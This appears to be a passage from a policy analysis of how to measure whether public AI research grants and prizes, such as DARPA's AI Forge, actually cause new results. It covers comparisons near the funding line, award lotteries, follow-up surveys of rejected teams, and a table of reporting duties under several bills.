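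Suppose an agency has 60 proposals and enough money for 20. An evaluator follows the ten lowest-ranked funded proposals and the ten highest-ranked rejected ones for three years. Seven of the funded projects and four of the rejected ones produce a tool that passes an independent test. This suggests that the awards added about three tools in this group, since about four would have appeared anyway, although the agency would count all seven in its annual report.

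Even that estimate is uncertain, because with ten teams in each group, a gap of this size would appear by chance more than a third of the time if the awards made no difference. AI Forge would also provide a small sample, since its announced budget would pay for only about 26 full-sized projects. Evaluators could enlarge the sample by combining several cycles or several agencies' programmes, but a one-year DARPA project and a four-year NSF grant may have quite different effects.

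The comparison has other limits:

- It applies to proposals near the line. The best proposals might have found money elsewhere, or might have been too ambitious for anyone else to fund.
- Losing teams often win other grants. The comparison then measures the effect of this award over the next best option, which is useful to know but smaller than the effect of having no money.
- Losers can use the winners' tools. AI Forge's open licences encourage this, and the more the losers benefit, the less the awards seem to have achieved.
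- Officials may not follow the scores. If they pick a lower-scoring proposal because they know something good about it, the two groups are no longer alike.

A lottery would deal with the last problem. The agency would fund the clearly excellent proposals, reject the clearly weak ones and draw lots among those that reviewers can't rank. The winners and losers of the draw would then be alike on average, though the lottery wouldn't make either group larger. Some applicants would resent losing a year's work to a draw, even if the usual process is partly luck too.

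Access to computers may be easier to study than grants. The National AI Research Resource pilot has supported far more projects than AI Forge could. If it had more suitable applicants than places, it could give them all access but choose at random who starts this year and who starts next, then compare their work after the first year. The study would measure the value of a year of computing time rather than of a research programme, but computing may be what university laboratories that want to study large models lack most.

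When a programme makes very few awards, a simple follow-up is probably the best option. A year after the decision, the agency asks each losing team whether it did the project anyway, who paid for it and how long it was delayed. If eight of ten teams that narrowly missed funding went ahead on a similar schedule, the programme probably added little near the funding line. If only one did, the money mattered more. Teams that hope for a future grant have a reason to say they couldn't do the work without one, so the agency should check their answers against dated papers and public code.

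### What the reporting duties would reveal

Few of the existing or proposed duties would produce this evidence.

| Duty or practice | Is the explanation true? | Does it help with a task? | Did public money cause the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User studies in DARPA's Explainable AI programme | Seldom tested | Tested, mostly against the same system without explanations | Not tested |
| Credit notices under Regulation B | Reasons must be accurate, but no test is specified | Not tested | Does not apply |
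| Yearly report on NIST's AI centre under H.R. 9363 | Only if the centre adopts such a measure | Only if the centre adopts such a measure | Not required |
| Report on the prizes in S. 3336 | No test required | No test required | Not required |
| Targets and audit study in the Future of AI Innovation Act | Depends on the targets officials choose | Depends on the targets officials choose | The audit study would ask |
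| AI Forge's final demonstrations | Only if the organisers set a suitable test | Only with a comparison without the tool | Not tested |

Homeland Security officials could meet the reporting requirement in S. 3336 with little more than a list of winners and a description of their methods. To learn more, Congress would have to ask how the entries performed compared with a simple method, and whether the winners would have done the work without the prize.

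Only the Future of AI Innovation Act, which has not passed, would order a study of additionality, meaning whether the funding led to work that would not have happened without it. The auditors could question losing entrants, but memories fade and small teams break up, so the agency should record each team's plans and costs when the team enters.

AI Forge could do most of this without a new law. Besides keeping test cases secret until each demonstration, the organisers could require teams to run a simple method and a random control on the same cases. They could also save every abstract's score and, a year later, contact the teams that were narrowly rejected. The first application round has already closed, so DARPA can study its applicants this way only if somebody kept the rankings.
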